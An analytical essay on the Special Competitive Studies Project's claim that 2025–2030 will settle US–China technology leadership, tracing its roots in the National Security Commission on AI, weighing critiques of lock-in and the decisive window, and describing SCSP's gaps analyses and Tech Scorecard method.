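# The Special Competitive Studies Project's thesis that 2025–2030 will decide US–China technology leadership

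## From the National Security Commission on AI to the 2022 report

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that works on technology and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021 and chairs it, and his family's foundation funds it. In September 2022 SCSP published its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*. In it, SCSP argued that the United States and China are competing for technological leadership, that the contest will reach its critical point between 2025 and 2030, and that Washington must reorganise itself to win.

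Before the 2022 report, Schmidt and several of his colleagues had already served on the National Security Commission on AI, a federal commission that reached similar conclusions about artificial intelligence. The report is best read as the commission's argument extended to other technologies and tied to the years 2025–2030.

### The commission and its two dates

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 through the annual defence authorisation act. According to the *Preface* to its final report, the commission's task was to advise the President and Congress on advancing AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for national security and defence. It could not spend money or make rules.

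The commission had fifteen members. The Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce one, as HSToday reported, and members of Congress chose the rest. Schmidt was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice-chair. Several other members came from the technology industry. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. The members also included a university president, a former telecommunications regulator and a scientist from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, ran the staff.

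The commission submitted its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021). News coverage focused on one sentence from NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*. HSToday and Axios, in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), both quoted its statement that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to pass the United States as the world's leader in AI within ten years "if current trends do not change". The report's ninth chapter, NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, makes a compatible but much weaker claim, which reads more like an estimate. It acknowledges that the leading indexes of AI development generally put the United States ahead, but judges that the gap was closing quickly and that China had "a reasonable chance" of overtaking the United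 States in the coming decade.

The ten-year horizon matches the target in China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, issued in 2017 by the State Council, the country's cabinet, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that they took seriously China's ambition to surpass the United States "within a decade". They were right to, though a published target is better evidence of what a government wants than of what it will achieve. The plan also had a domestic purpose, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) places within a broader economic strategy. China's leaders were looking for new sources of growth and saw AI as a field where state direction could help close the gap with the United States.

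The commissioners set an earlier date for the American side, writing that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Pentagon, this meant building shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands the technology, and faster ways of buying and budgeting. It also meant giving up weapons ill-suited to AI-enabled warfare, designing new concepts of how to fight, and setting measurable goals for readiness. The commissioners considered the shortage of skilled people the greatest obstacle. They warned that the American military could lose its technical advantage within the decade if it did not move faster.

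Both dates in SCSP's later thesis were already in use in 2021, 2025 as a deadline for part of the US government and 2030 as a target Beijing had set for itself. Nobody had yet combined them into a single period in which the whole US–China contest for technology leadership would be settled.

The commission recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Schmidt and Work suggested perhaps $35 billion more to revive chip manufacturing, and foresaw "hundreds of billions" in federal spending in the years ahead. But the commissioners denied that they wanted a state-directed economy, and they opposed cutting all research and commercial ties with China. They favoured "targeted disentanglement", limited to sensitive sectors, and a regular high-level dialogue between the two governments on science and technology.

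### Why AI alone seemed too narrow

Chips are the clearest example of why the commission's leaders came to look beyond AI. Every AI system runs on chips, and Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced ones. A country with the world's best AI researchers could still lose its lead if it lost access to that plant. NSCAI concluded that leadership in AI was "necessary but not sufficient" for overall technological leadership. The commissioners called for an official list of the most important technologies and for American leadership in eight fields: AI, microelectronics, biotechnology, quantum computing, 5G mobile networks, robotics and autonomous systems, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and energy storage.

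The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read the document the same way. Its commentary *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published the day the document was released, described the commission's work as "about more than AI" and as the start of an effort to write a national strategy for technology in general. In the preface to the 2022 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari gave this broader aim as the reason for carrying on, writing that the commission had left "much unfinished business" and that "getting AI right was only the beginning".

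NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced SCSP, funded by his family's private foundation, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. Bajraktari became chief executive and brought much of the commission's staff with him. Work joined the board of advisers, along with Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's head of policy under President Obama; Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration; and William "Mac" Thornberry, a Texas Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee. The defence act for fiscal year 2021, in which Congress adopted a number of NSCAI's recommendations, is named after Thornberry. The board was bipartisan, but its members had all made their careers in defence and foreign policy, and they shared the view that rivalry with China should organise American policy. SCSP itself describes competition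 as its "organizing principle".

As its subject widened, SCSP adopted the term "general purpose technology", which runs through all its later work and means a technology that improves many other sectors, as electricity did. By 2022 SCSP had named five that it expected to shape leadership in 2030: AI, computing, networks, biotechnology, and the generation and storage of energy. Including AI was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, because the commissioners had written in 2021 that AI was "not even comparable" to a general purpose technology like electricity, meaning that they thought it was something larger.

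A technology platform is a widely used system, digital or physical, that other people build on and depend on, such as a mobile network, a cloud service or a payment system. SCSP considers platforms important because dependence gives the owner leverage. In its description of an American defeat, countries that rely on Chinese networks and services are unwilling to oppose Beijing in a crisis. Positional advantage is SCSP's term for a country's lead over a rival in a given technology. SCSP judges it by both a country's research and the technology it has put into use, so a country can publish the best papers in a field and still be behind.

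### The Rockefeller precedent

Schmidt and Bajraktari modelled the new organisation on the Special Studies Project, which ran from 1956 to 1960. That project was the idea of Nelson Rockefeller, then president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family philanthropy. He hired Henry Kissinger, a member of the Harvard faculty, to direct it. Panels of prominent people from business, universities and government wrote reports on defence, foreign policy, the economy and American democracy, which the project published together in 1961 as *Prospect for America*. SCSP adopted the name, adding the word "Competitive", and copied the project's private family funding and division into panels. It also aimed to produce what the original members had called a "working consensus".

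Kissinger personally links the two projects. He wrote the letter that opens the 2022 report, and in both periods he saw a rival gaining on the United States and technologies that would change economic and military power. In 2021, Schmidt and Work had already quoted his remark that statesmen have the greatest scope for action when they know least, and that by the time they know enough, the scope has often gone. SCSP's case for a critical window depends heavily on this argument for acting early on incomplete evidence.

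The Rockefeller project is a less reassuring model than SCSP suggests. Its most influential product was the report of its military panel, which it rushed out in January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The panel urged a large arms build-up, and the press reported its warning that the Soviet Union might take the lead within two years. President Eisenhower took up many of the recommendations that month. Yet by late 1961 American intelligence had concluded that the United States was well ahead in long-range missiles. The panel's eminent members had influenced policy with a warning that overestimated the Soviet Union. This suggests that the standing of a panel's members is a poor guide to whether its dates are right. It is not evidence about China in the 2020s, which has an industrial base the Soviet Union never had.

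### How SCSP made the 2022 report

SCSP set up six panels, on technology platforms, the economy, society, foreign policy, defence and intelligence. Between October 2021 and August 2022 it held four board meetings and 26 panel meetings, which drew on more than 225 experts. Its staff also held over 400 conversations, or "engagements", with people in business, universities, civil society and government.

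These numbers measure consultation, not agreement. SCSP's announcement, *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022), describes the result as "not a 'consensus' report" but the staff's own synthesis, and the report itself warns that not everyone consulted may endorse it. By contrast, fifteen named commissioners had voted on the text produced by SCSP's predecessor, NSCAI. As a federal advisory committee, NSCAI also had to meet in public and answer requests for its records, though it did so only after a lawsuit by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group. SCSP is a private organisation and has no such duties, so readers of the 2022 report can see its footnotes and list of contributors, but not the drafts or the disagreements.

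Schmidt and Bajraktari described the 2022 report as "an initial why and what". It was meant to set out the logic for action and an agenda, including some immediate steps for the federal government. The "how", meaning detailed plans for each technology with the organisation and money they would need, was to follow over the next year. It is therefore unfair to fault the report for being thin on costs and implementation, which it did not attempt to cover. It is fair to scrutinise its reasoning about why the contest is urgent, because the later plans take that reasoning for granted.

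### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022, a month after the report came out, Eamon Javers of CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI legislation in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups, and that he had kept making such investments while he chaired NSCAI. A spokesperson said Schmidt had followed all the rules while on the commission, and CNBC reported no sign that he had broken any.

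Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, had made the complaint before the CNBC story, in April of that year. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that when Schmidt joined NSCAI, he filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial interests, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, and that the commission withheld all of it when EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. This partly reconciles the two sides, because Schmidt could comply fully with the disclosure rules while the public learned nothing of what he had disclosed.

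The holdings Winters listed included Rebellion Defense, which builds AI to sell to the military, and a 20 per cent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. PYMNTS, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, cited a press count of at least 57 AI investments by venture funds that Schmidt owned or had a stake in. Winters called SCSP a "privatized version" of the commission. He also complained that NSCAI had asked for a great deal of money for AI but had made no specific proposals to protect individuals from AI's harms.

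NSCAI recognised that its members could have conflicts of interest. Moore and Horvitz, who worked for Google and Microsoft, abstained on two of the sixteen chapters for that reason, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. But this was a narrow remedy, because the whole report is a case for spending more on the industry that employed them.

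Two reports by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, describe further conflicts of interest. *Working the Refs* found that Schmidt and people acting for him had played a major role in shaping the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and that the law could benefit companies in his network of investments. This suggests he could profit from alarm about China. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* found that he had also pursued personal and business connections with that industry while warning against it, and cited a $17 million investment by his private foundation in 2019. Such an investment would give him some reason to play the threat down. Together, these conflicts make it hard to say in which direction Schmidt's finances would have influenced his judgement.

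The criticism weakens the recommendations much more than the factual claims. When a commission that includes several technology executives recommends large public spending on technology, a reader should want an independent estimate of how much is needed and who will receive it. But whether China is gaining in batteries or falling behind in chips does not depend on what Schmidt owns, and people with no stake in the answer can check it.

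Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this distinction itself. It names Schmidt and SCSP among those who shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China, and accepts that some advocates of the race story are "true believers with legitimate concerns", but argues that the story is mistaken whatever the motives behind it. Its main evidence is that Beijing's plans treat AI as a tool for the whole economy and show little sign of a state-led sprint towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. This is a serious objection to the view that the two countries are racing to build one decisive machine. It is a weaker objection to the 2022 report, where the prize is "dominant market share" across a range of technologies, because a China that concentrates on spreading AI through its factories and exports is quite close to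 the rival SCSP describes.

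## The claim that 2025–2030 is decisive

In a short passage headed "Why 2025-2030" in its 2022 report, SCSP calls those years "a critical window where tech trends and strategic competition will come to a head" and concludes that Americans who want to change the course of the contest must organise now. A few pages earlier, it makes the stronger claim that by the end of the decade "we will know" whether free expression or censorship will shape the world, and whether democratic or authoritarian government has prevailed.

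SCSP also describes a defeat in which China captures most of the trillions of dollars that the next technologies generate, and its companies replace American ones in cloud services, social media and internet search. In this scenario, China annexes Taiwan, which made 92 per cent of the most advanced chips in 2022, then cuts off America's supply of chips and rare earth minerals. The American military is crippled and the economy falls into a depression. SCSP calls a losing scenario "plausible" but doesn't estimate its probability. The omission is unfortunate because the outcomes range from a commercial setback, such as losing the cloud market, to the annexation of Taiwan, which would probably mean a war.

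The passage runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- **Leverage:** action now will achieve more than the same action later.
- **Visibility:** by 2030 observers will be able to tell who has won.
- **Permanence:** whoever is ahead in 2030 will be hard to dislodge.

For instance, a country might have its best chance to build a battery industry in 2026, even though the winner would not be clear until 2040 and might lose its lead by 2050.

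SCSP's thesis depends most on the claim that the outcome in 2030 will be permanent. Otherwise, a bad result would be a reason to try harder in the 2030s. SCSP writes on the last page of the report's technology chapter that the response to the coming wave of technologies "will determine who wins the 21st century", which leaves little doubt that it believes the outcome will last. Yet elsewhere in the report it asks for institutions that can sustain strategy across "a multi-decade competition", and observes that general purpose technologies drive growth for decades once widely adopted. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to weaken the claim that the outcome will be visible by 2030. We might know by then who had built the leading platforms, but not what would come of them.

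### The premises

SCSP gives its reasons in half a dozen paragraphs, and a reader has to fill in some of the steps from other chapters. Set out in order, they are:

1. Companies and countries are now settling which platforms will dominate in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and new forms of energy.
2. Whoever establishes those platforms will keep the lead, because switching to a rival system is costly (lock-in).
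3. That lead turns into political and military power.
4. China must carry out key parts of its plan this decade, before demographic and economic decline closes its own window. Its leaders may therefore take more risks before 2030, including over Taiwan.
5. The European Union, China and others are writing the rules for AI and the digital world, while the United States has no national approach.
6. A presidential term begins in 2025, and Congress has one full legislative cycle before then.

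The last premise is about Washington's schedule, not technology. It was a good reason to publish recommendations in 2022, but it would have been just as good if the platforms were going to take until 2045 to settle. It is also more important than its place in the list suggests, because it sets the year the window opens. The closing year is Beijing's own target date for AI. The passage contains no estimate of how long any of the technologies will take to mature.

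Foreign rule-making is a reason to act quickly, but it gives little reason to expect the outcome to last, since governments can rewrite their rules. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's strictest requirements. Technical standards are harder to change than laws because engineers build equipment to fit them, which is again an argument about lock-in.

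### Lock-in, tested on 5G and chips

SCSP's framework for judging which technologies matter leaves lock-in as an open question. SCSP asks officials to consider whether a technology has scarce factors of production, network effects (a service grows more useful as more people join it) or some other feature that protects the first mover. In arguing that 2025–2030 is decisive, SCSP assumes the answer is yes in four very different fields, but its own histories of 5G and chips suggest that the answer varies.

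In 5G, Chinese companies were on their way to controlling the network hardware for large parts of the world, and the United States had no alternative ready for the market. An American diplomatic campaign and export controls on chips then slowed them. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove equipment made by Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, at an estimated cost of up to £2 billion. Lock-in made leaving slow and expensive, but a rich country could still do it.

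SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* (2024), the successor to the 2022 report, accepted that China had won the race to deploy commercial 5G around the world, but said the contest over the next generation of networks had "yet to be decided". This implies that winning one generation does not lock in the next.

American companies pioneered the chip industry, but their early lead did not keep manufacturing in the United States, because using cheap suppliers abroad made business sense. By 2022, SCSP reported, the American share of production was at a historic low and a few East Asian companies made all the most advanced chips. Congress responded that year with the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip-making.

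At the most advanced end of the industry, however, the lead of America and its allies has been very hard to break. SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the incoming president, cites estimates that China's government has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s, at least double what Washington has committed. Yet *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude AI models, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Only one company, which is Dutch, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China cannot buy them. This is the kind of lock-in SCSP described, and for now it works against China. It seems to last where the know-how is hard to copy and the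 leader keeps investing.

AI models are a harder case. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security, reports that Chinese laboratories publish their models openly and sell access at a steep discount. American models are still slightly more capable, but their makers risk losing users around the world and, with them, the ability to set technical standards. This supports SCSP's premise that the platforms are being settled now, but it is weaker support for lock-in, because anyone can download an open model, run it on their own machines and later replace it. Users may come to depend on the tools and habits built around a family of models, but the developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else is running.

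### From market share to power

SCSP writes that countries dependent on China vote differently in international bodies and change their position on Taiwan. Some may do so under pressure, but others may buy Chinese networks because their governments were already friendly to Beijing.

Rare earths are better evidence. According to *Tech Edge* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), China "weaponized its control of rare earth processing" in 2025. SCSP deserves some credit for putting a rare-earth cut-off in its losing scenario three years earlier. But China's leverage came from refining minerals, an old industry it had built up over decades, not from any of the new platforms whose fate SCSP expects to be settled in the late 2020s.

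The 2022 report itself contains a precedent that complicates the military half of the premise. The United States was the first to combine precise long-range weapons with networks that find their targets. SCSP says this gave it an unmatched advantage from the end of the Cold War, but that China and Russia have since largely reached parity. Moving first did bring military power, and it lasted about thirty years, which is long enough to matter but much less than a century.

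### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most developed case against judging great powers by their early technological leads. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general purpose technologies raise productivity only as they spread through many industries, which takes decades. In his account, the country that gains most is the one with the broadest supply of ordinary engineers able to put them to use. He contrasts this with the familiar account, in which a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits while it has few rivals.

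Ding's cases are the industrial revolutions, and in two of them a forecast based on early market share would have been wrong. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy, largely by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering across its factories. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. It did not, and Ding's explanation is that the United States was better at spreading computing through the rest of its economy.

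SCSP can partly reply that its idea of positional advantage already includes technology in use, and that it asks for plans that prepare the economy for "diffusion and adoption". A country that wants more engineers in 2040 should also start training them now. These points support the claim about leverage, but the other two claims remain doubtful because, on Ding's account, 2030 is far too early to see who has won. AI may spread faster than electricity did, and SCSP notes that ChatGPT quickly passed 100 million users. But opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory, and the gains from electricity came from reorganising factories.

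CSIS reaches a similar view by looking at present-day industries. It argues that leadership comes from ecosystems of firms, researchers, suppliers and institutions, "not individual breakthroughs", and that different technologies need different ecosystems. Jet engines depend on decades of partnership and strict certification, and China still has no certified commercial jet engine in flight, though the government has made it a priority for years. Rare earths depend on processing plants and patient investors, and AI depends on deep capital markets and research networks. These technologies are very unlikely to all reach their turning points in the same five years. CSIS calls the contest a "long game" and also wants Congress to act in 2026. The two positions are consistent, since slow work has to start early.

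A related objection is that the contest has no finish line. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) points out that AI development has gone on for decades and will continue for decades more. On this view, a lead of a few months amounts to a tie, and each country's rate of improvement is more informative. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China is running several AI races at once, over efficient models, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America’s Moonshot Moment in AI* starts from the opposite premise, that races do have finish lines, and urges Washington to set one by choosing national goals for adopting AI, though goals that one country sets for itself will not settle which country has won.

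Still, a contest can have points of no return even if it never ends. The window in the Brookings title is an example. The piece argues that American technology depends on talented young engineers from abroad, and that those who go elsewhere today will be missing from American companies for years. This is a specific reason why delay is harmful, which SCSP doesn't give for most of its technologies, and it doesn't depend on anyone winning by 2030.

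### Whether China is running out of time

SCSP argues that China's opportunity "will quickly close" as its demographic and economic trends worsen, unless technology offers a way out. It cites a study it commissioned from the consultancy Fathom. The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley made this argument most fully in *Danger Zone*, which appeared a month before SCSP's 2022 report. They argue that a rising power is most dangerous when it has peaked and expects to decline, as they believe Germany did before 1914 and Japan did before 1941. They expected China to be most dangerous in the 2020s.

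Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors replied in *Foreign Affairs* that same August that China had not reached its peak. They argued that its problems would take effect slowly and that its leaders had time to wait. The disagreement matters because the premise depends on what Chinese leaders believe. SCSP writes that they "know the window will close", but one page earlier it describes the same leaders as claiming that the future is theirs and that economic power is shifting from West to East. Their private views may differ from their public claims, but SCSP offers no evidence of what those views are.

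On Taiwan, SCSP relies partly on testimony by General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, that China wanted to be able to take the island by 2027. According to the headline of the article SCSP cites, Milley also saw no near-term intent to invade. The 2027 date therefore refers to a capability that China may not use.

Evidence since then has favored Mastro and Scissors on the economics of technology. Brookings describes a China with deflation, a shrinking population and a burst property bubble that still matches American spending on research and development and deals with Washington as a peer. If decline has not yet slowed China's technological progress, Beijing has less reason to gamble before 2030, and the rivalry will probably continue well after that date.

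### How the claim changed after 2022

SCSP restated its case in May 2024 in *Vision for Competitiveness*, which it modelled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War. NSC-68 also gave a critical date, warning that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough atomic bombs for a devastating surprise attack. The attack never came, though defenders of the paper can argue that the American build-up deterred it.

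SCSP kept the same dates, writing that "Success between 2025 and 2030 is critical", but changed its assessment of China. It now called China "in many ways a deeply flawed" competitor, with a property crisis, high youth unemployment and a population past its peak, and judged that the slowdown had delayed, "possibly in perpetuity", China's hope of becoming the world's largest economy. SCSP was no less worried, because it thought these problems could make Beijing more aggressive abroad.

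If the window is urgent whether China is strong or weak, no news about China's economy can count against the thesis. The two dangers also differ, because a weaker China is less likely to dominate world markets, even if it is more likely to start a war. A plan to win markets is not obviously the right answer to the risk of war. SCSP also loosened its timetable a little, writing that biotechnology, networks, computing, energy and manufacturing would shape the fate of nations "in this decade and the next".

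In 2026 SCSP still describes its subject on its home page as "the decisive decade", and a profile of the organisation on an events site repeats that "2025-2030 is the critical window". The home page also says that decisions made "in the coming years" will settle the future for decades, a phrase that isn't tied to specific dates.

### Whether a small lead in AI compounds

The largest addition in 2024 was artificial general intelligence (AGI). SCSP wrote that if some form of AGI was approaching, "the arc of history will bend toward the nations" that had understood and prepared for it. It did not explain why reaching AGI first should matter so much. Others have since given a reason, which is the best available argument for a short and decisive window.

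In its 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips becomes an advantage in algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself". A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms. As AI systems do more of the research themselves, the same computing power also supplies more researchers, and each generation of models helps to build the next. Anthropic believes that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightens export controls and stops Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and would profit from these measures. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line.

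Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI doubles a laboratory's research speed once its models reach a certain level, and that an American laboratory gets there six months before a Chinese one. In those six months the American laboratory does a year's worth of research at the old pace, so the gap in capability doubles. The Chinese laboratory then speeds up too, and six months later it reaches the point where the American one was when that speedup began, so it is still six months behind. Acceleration alone therefore widens the gap in capability but not the gap in time. For the gap in time to grow, the leader must also be able to accelerate more than the follower, which is why Anthropic puts so much weight on chips. If the follower can learn from the leader's published work or from its models' answers, the gap in time may shrink.

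The first step of the argument is well supported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's development work, although it adds that a system able to design its successor unaided does not yet exist and is "not inevitable". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers disagree about whether this speed-up is the start of a self-improving loop or the result of people using better tools.

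SCSP comes close to the compounding argument without making it. In 2024 it wrote that AI would transform "the very process of innovation", and mentioned in a footnote that engineers use AI to design AI chips. But it didn't say in its section on AGI that this would turn a small lead into a large one. In the January 2025 memo, SCSP promises that the right programme can "secure dominance for the next century", but again doesn't explain how. It also calls AGI the next general purpose technology, after mechanisation, electrification and digitisation. Those technologies took decades to spread, and countries that adopted them late could still prosper. This history doesn't support the promise of century-long dominance, which belongs to the compounding argument.

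Two people whose ideas are close to SCSP's have made the case more explicitly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that automated AI research could make a lead of months decisive. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the essay with an earlier SCSP document and concludes that mainstream Washington was already moving the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt co-wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, warns that AI improving AI could give one state overwhelming power. If they are right, AI has a critical window because it can speed up its own development, but this argument does not extend to batteries or 5G.

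### What belief in a first-mover advantage does

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), from the policy research institute RAND, reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which participants have to decide this question under pressure. The exercise is one of a series of two-hour crisis games, which Rich Girven of RAND says has drawn policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the participants must recommend a course of action to the president.

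Participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support. Participants have to judge whether either claim is credible, how much time they have, and what the United States would lose if China reached AGI first.

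Participants' answers depended heavily on what they already believed. Predd and colleagues found that those who thought AGI would confer a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. That belief also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Participants who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

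We cannot infer from six runs with invited players how a real administration would behave, and the runs provide no evidence on whether the advantage exists. They do show why SCSP's claim about permanence needs better support. Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race driven by the expectation of a lasting advantage as itself a serious danger to the United States. The participants in Two Moonshots seem to have sensed the difficulty, as they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gives a durable advantage to whoever builds it first.

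## Who is ahead, by SCSP's assessments and by others

If 2025–2030 is deciding the contest, repeated measurements should show one country pulling away in a technology and the other failing to catch up. SCSP compared the United States and China in 2022, in January 2025 and, one technology at a time, during 2026. It changed its method after the January 2025 comparison, so some apparent changes of leader may result from the new method.

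### The gaps analyses of 2022 and 2025

SCSP calls the first two comparisons gaps analyses. Both cover the twelve technology areas that it expected to drive competition with China from 2025 to 2030. For each area, the analysts judge who is ahead and which way the trend is going, and say how confident they are in both judgements. The closest SCSP comes to defining a lead is a footnote in *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), which says analysts should look at "actual fielded capabilities", meaning technology in use, and treat counts of research papers as indirect evidence. The measures differ between technologies, and SCSP gives no threshold for calling a lead.

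In the 2022 report, SCSP gave the United States a small lead in AI and put China ahead in 5G, commercial drones and lithium batteries. Two months later, its panel on technology platforms published *Harnessing the New Geometry of Innovation*, which classes AI as contested. Very little can have happened in between to justify the change, as ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. "A small lead" and "contested" probably mean much the same thing, so the change in wording is weak evidence that anything has shifted.

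By January 2025 SCSP rated China ahead in four areas and the United States in five, and called three contested.

| Technology | Leader, January 2025 (confidence) | Trend, January 2025 (confidence) | SCSP in other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced batteries | China (high) | Contested (low) | 2022: China |
| Advanced manufacturing | China (high) | China (medium) | 2026: China, in robotics |
| Commercial drones | China (high) | China (high) | 2022: China |
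| 5G | China (high) | China (high) | 2022: China |
| AI | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) | 2022: small US lead, then contested |
| Biopharmaceuticals | Contested (moderate) | Contested (moderate) | 2026: US, in biotechnology as a whole |
| Next-generation networks (low-orbit satellites) | Contested (moderate) | US (moderate) | – |
| Fusion energy | US (high) | Contested (low) | – |
| Internet platforms | US (moderate) | Contested (moderate) | – |
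| Quantum | US (moderate) | Contested (moderate) | 2026: slight US lead |
| Semiconductors | US (high) | US (moderate) | – |
| Synthetic biology | US (low) | US (low) | 2026: US, in biotechnology as a whole |
| Autonomous vehicles | Not covered | Not covered | 2026: China |
| Small modular reactors | Not covered | Not covered | 2026: China in four of five categories |

SCSP has high confidence in all four Chinese leads but in only two of the five American ones. China's leads are mostly in things that are easy to count. In 2023 China had the capacity to make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, against 93 in the United States. Chinese plants used less than 40 per cent of their capacity, but even 40 per cent would be about seven times what American plants could make at full capacity. One Chinese company, DJI, held nearly 70 per cent of the world drone market.

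The contests in batteries, drones and 5G look the most settled. China led in all three in 2022 and still led in 2025, despite American subsidies, tariffs and bans, which is evidence that a lead can last. But China took these leads before the critical window opened, which is evidence that the decisive moves, at least in these industries, came before the late 2020s.

The American leads are harder to interpret. SCSP rates the United States ahead in semiconductors with high confidence, although the most advanced chips come from East Asia. "Ahead" must mean that the United States and its allies control the designs and machines and can withhold them. The position is nearly reversed for older kinds of chip, where China is forecast to have 39 per cent of world production by 2027.

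Fusion is a more unusual case because nobody has a fusion power plant yet. SCSP bases its confidence on a 2022 experiment at an American laboratory, which got more energy out of a fusion reaction than went in, and on private investment, where American companies had raised over $6 billion of the $8 billion invested worldwide. But the Chinese government was spending about $1.5 billion a year on fusion, nearly twice the US government's budget, and experts thought China could overtake the United States and Europe in magnetic fusion within three or four years.

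Timing is a bigger problem for the thesis. In January 2025 SCSP expected quantum computing to need another five to ten years to reach the market, which means 2030 at the earliest. The US Department of Energy's fusion strategy places infrastructure and supply-chain problems in the 2030s and large-scale deployment problems in the 2040s. SCSP judges leadership by fielded capability, and neither field will have much of it by 2030.

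SCSP was also careless in places. It lists AI as an American lead in its key findings but as contested in the chapter on AI. It rates satellite networks as contested but calls the American lead in launching them "commanding", with about 6,764 Starlink satellites in orbit against 36 for a new Chinese rival. In synthetic biology, it credits China with 70 per cent of the world's fermentation capacity and the United States with 34 per cent, which adds up to 104 per cent. It also reports 4 million 5G base stations in China and 100,000 in the United States, which would give China more than nine times as many per person, but its own per-person figures put the ratio below three. China is ahead in 5G on either figure, but errors of this size could change a close rating.

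### How the Tech Scorecard works

For 2026 SCSP designed a more formal method, the Tech Scorecard, which compares the two countries in five categories:

- **Innovation leadership:** who is working at the cutting edge.
- **Industrial capacity:** who can produce the technology at scale.
- **Market ecosystem:** who has the capital and customers to sustain it.
- **Talent pipeline:** who trains, attracts and keeps skilled people.
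- **National leverage:** whose government makes better use of strategy, regulation and alliances.

This definition of leadership is broader than the one in the gaps analyses. It includes trained engineers and a national strategy, which help a country lead later but are not technology in use. A country could therefore win most of the categories with fewer working machines than its rival.

The analysts proceed in six steps:

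1. They choose metrics that suit the technology and its stage of development.
2. They give each metric high, medium or low importance, according to how well it measures the category. Robot output, for instance, has high importance for industrial capacity in robotics. A metric loses importance if it duplicates another or if the data are poor.
3. They collect data, and fill gaps with proxies and expert judgement.
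4. They score each country on each metric from 1 (negligible) to 5 (dominant).
5. They judge which country each metric has been moving towards. The period varies from a year for research to as much as a decade for national strategy.
6. They multiply the scores by their weights, add them up and convert the total back to a scale of 1 to 5, a step called normalisation. The country with the higher score leads the category. For the category's trend, they make a weighted count of the metrics moving each way.

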